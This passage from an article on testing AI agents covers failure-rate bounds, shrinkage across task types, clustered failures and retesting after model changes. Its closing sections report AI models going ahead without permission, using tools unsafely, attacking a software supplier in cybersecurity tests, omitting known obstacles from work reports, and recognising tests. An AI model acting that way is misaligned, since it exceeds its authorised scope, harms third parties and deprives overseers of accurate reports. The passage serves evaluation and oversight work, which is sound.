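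The same applies to a test with no failures. If 300 successful runs consist of 20 runs on each of 15 invoices, they show that the agent handles those 15 dependably, but it could still fail every time on up to 18% of the company's invoices. The 1% bound holds only if the operator draws a new invoice for each run, from the same mix the agent will process.

Most of the test runs for each task type should therefore use different examples. Repeating the same example is useful mainly after a failure. If the agent fails on an invoice in all ten further runs, that kind of invoice probably needs its own task type. If it fails in only one of the ten, the operator cannot route the problem elsewhere, and the risk applies to the whole type.

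### When testing can't reach the threshold

Few operators can carry out thousands of test runs for each task type, so high-exposure work usually needs limits on the damage an agent can do, more frequent reviews, or both.

When the damage from each mistake is limited, an operator can judge an agent by its expected loss instead of requiring every run to succeed. After 300 clean test runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, the chance of completing 400 refunds without a mistake is only about 2%, so the operator can't promise that, but can promise no more than four mistakes on average. If the payment system refuses any refund over $50 and each mistake costs no more than that, the expected loss is at most $200 per 400 refunds. The operator can compare that with the cost of having people do the work.

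Reviewing after every ten runs instead of every hundred cuts the number of clean test runs needed from 5,840 to 584. As with the invoice job, more frequent review helps only if the reviewer can still undo a mistake.

Reviewed live work can also supply much of the evidence. If a person checks every refund at first, each one counts as a test run on the mix of customers the agent will face. Once enough refunds have passed, the operator can review less often. But the upper bound on the failure rate has to allow for failures the reviewers miss. If they catch half, 300 runs with no reported failure support a bound of about 2%, not 1%.

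### Whether the worst type is just unlucky

An operator who tests many task types and removes the worst ones may remove some that only had unlucky runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of 100 task types, and the operator runs each type five times. On average, about two types will show three or fewer successes, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. The operator might conclude that the agent succeeds only 60% of the time on that type, when the true rate is 95%.

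Hierarchical models deal with this by treating the types as a group. Milletarì and Kundu model each task's true success rate as a draw from a common distribution. The observed rates then vary for two reasons:

```
variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/N
```

In the example, N is 5 and chance alone gives a variance of 0.0475/5, or 0.0095. If the variance of the observed rates is close to that, the test provides no evidence that the types differ. If it is larger, the excess is an estimate of the real differences between types.

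The same model leads to a standard correction for individual types, which statisticians call shrinkage. It moves each observed rate towards the average, and moves it further when chance explains more of the variation:

```
w = variance of true rates / variance of observed rates
corrected rate = average + w × (observed rate − average)
```

If all 100 types have the same true rate, w is zero and every corrected rate is 95%. If instead 90 types have a true rate of 98% and ten have 70%, the average is still about 95%. But the variance of the true rates is now 0.0071 and the variance of the observed rates is 0.0148, so w is 0.48. A type with three successes in five runs then gets a corrected rate of 78%. With the same 60% success rate over 20 runs, w would be 0.79 and the corrected rate would be 68%.

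The correction depends on what the operator assumes about the group. In this example, an operator who knew that every type had a success rate of either 98% or 70% would estimate 73% after three successes in five runs, not 78%. Shrinkage can therefore make a bad type look better than it is, particularly when the bad types are few and very different from the rest. Milletarì and Kundu caution that treating tasks as independent draws from a common population is a modelling assumption, and that related or hand-picked tasks may need a different model. Address changes and account deletions, for example, may have too little in common for results on one to be evidence about the other.

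Shrinkage is safer for deciding what to test next than for approving a type to run unattended. The operator can give each suspicious type 20 new runs and ignore the old ones. A type with a true success rate of 95% has a 98% chance of succeeding in at least 17 of them, while a type with a true rate of 70% has an 11% chance. If a reliable type had unlucky early runs, keeping it under review in the meantime takes some of the reviewers' time.

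A type that falls short of the requirement can also pass by luck, which is the more dangerous error. If an operator tests 100 types that all fall just short, about five will pass at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence only about one will, but a test that allows no failures then needs 54% more runs.

### Failures that come together

All these bounds assume that runs fail independently, as do Milletarì and Kundu, who leave dependent runs to future work. In practice, though, a faulty server or a changed file format can affect many runs at once.

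Suppose that on one day in 20 a fault in the system makes every run fail, and that the agent never fails otherwise. If the operator does all 300 test runs on one day, there is a 95% chance that every run succeeds. The operator will then calculate an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate of an agent that fails 5% of the time. Doing ten runs on each of 30 days reduces the chance of missing the fault to 21%. Spreading out the test requires no extra runs, so it is probably the easiest way to guard against this kind of error.

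Live failures can also reveal clustering. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. If such events are independent, the variance of the monthly counts should roughly equal the count expected from mileage and the overall trend. The ratio of variance to expected count was about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the clustering, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the fall from no change. An operator can calculate the same ratio from an agent's weekly failures. A ratio well above one suggests that the bounds are too optimistic.

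Dependence between failures also weakens checks by a second agent. If an agent fails 5% of the time and a checker misses 20% of failures, multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that a wrong result gets through. If both use the same model, the checker may misread a policy the same way the agent did, and the figure could be as high as 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying such rates without evidence of independence. An operator can get that evidence by running the checker on the agent's real failures and counting how many it catches.

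### When the model changes

A test result applies to the system tested, and an operator who uses a hosted model doesn't fully control that system. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed each agent's version and each model's name in their experiments, but the hosting company chose which build of the model to run. They note that builds, load and routing can change at any time without the customer knowing.

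Pan and colleagues propose treating reliability evidence as expired whenever the model, prompt, tools, policy or workflow changes. The operator would record the change and retest whatever it could affect. A task type that passed under the old version would go back to review until it passes again.

A newer model may perform worse than the one it replaces. In tests by GitLab, which sells a software development platform, GPT-6 Astra resolved 63.3% of tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 76.7%. Astra was 43% faster on a typical run and used 43% fewer tokens. GitLab suggests Astra for work that a team reviews before accepting it, and says Sol may be preferable when a change has to be right the first time. The benchmark is GitLab's own, and the percentages would fit 19 and 23 successes out of 30 tasks, so the difference could be chance. The result is still a good reason to retest before switching.

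GitLab also reports that Astra completed 100% of the tasks, meaning no run stalled, timed out or came back empty. Jarmak similarly describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them, according to an independent check. An operator who retests by counting finished runs would learn very little about how often the agent succeeds.

The operator can watch for unannounced changes by running a small set of known tasks every day. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on 98% of them, and the operator runs 20 a day and suspends unattended work if three or more fail in one day. If a silent change cuts the success rate to 80%, this rule has a 79% chance of catching it on the first day, and false alarms occur about once in 140 days. But if the rate falls only to 95%, the rule takes 13 days on average to react. By then, an agent that handles 100 requests a day will have made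 about 65 mistakes, compared with about 26 at its normal rate. Detecting small changes therefore requires a full retest at regular intervals.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model occasionally went ahead with a project without asking permission, and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

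Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. An average over all the tests might have concealed that trade-off. OpenAI held the model back because of particular kinds of failure, which is the same principle as deciding type by type.

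Outsiders can't tell whether the decision followed a procedure like the one above. The press accounts give no failure rate, number of test runs or pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra, so "occasionally" could mean one run in ten or one in 10,000. They also don't say whether OpenAI compared the model with a fixed limit or with its predecessor, which Rai says was less deceptive.

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test of difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. Ten clean runs would be enough to show that Astra did better than Sol on this test, but Astra's true rate could still be as high as 26%. After 1,000 clean runs, that upper bound would fall to 0.3%.

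A clean result on one test may also not carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity work with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra was far better than Sol at staying within bounds on OpenAI's test but far worse on the institute's. An operator who treated "stays within scope" as a single task type would have been misled by either test alone.

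Large developers can test on a scale that most operators can't. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. With no failures, a test of that size would put the failure rate below about one in 18,000. Monitors did flag serious misbehaviour, though about half as often as for Sol. Even with this much test data, OpenAI did not rely on testing alone and added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

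OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Reporting was one of the two weaknesses that had kept GPT-6.1 from release, so OpenAI evidently accepts some shortfall there, but the quoted passages don't make clear how much.

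The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even thousands of clean test runs will overstate how well it behaves in unattended work. Reviewed live runs are less prone to this problem because the agent is doing real work.
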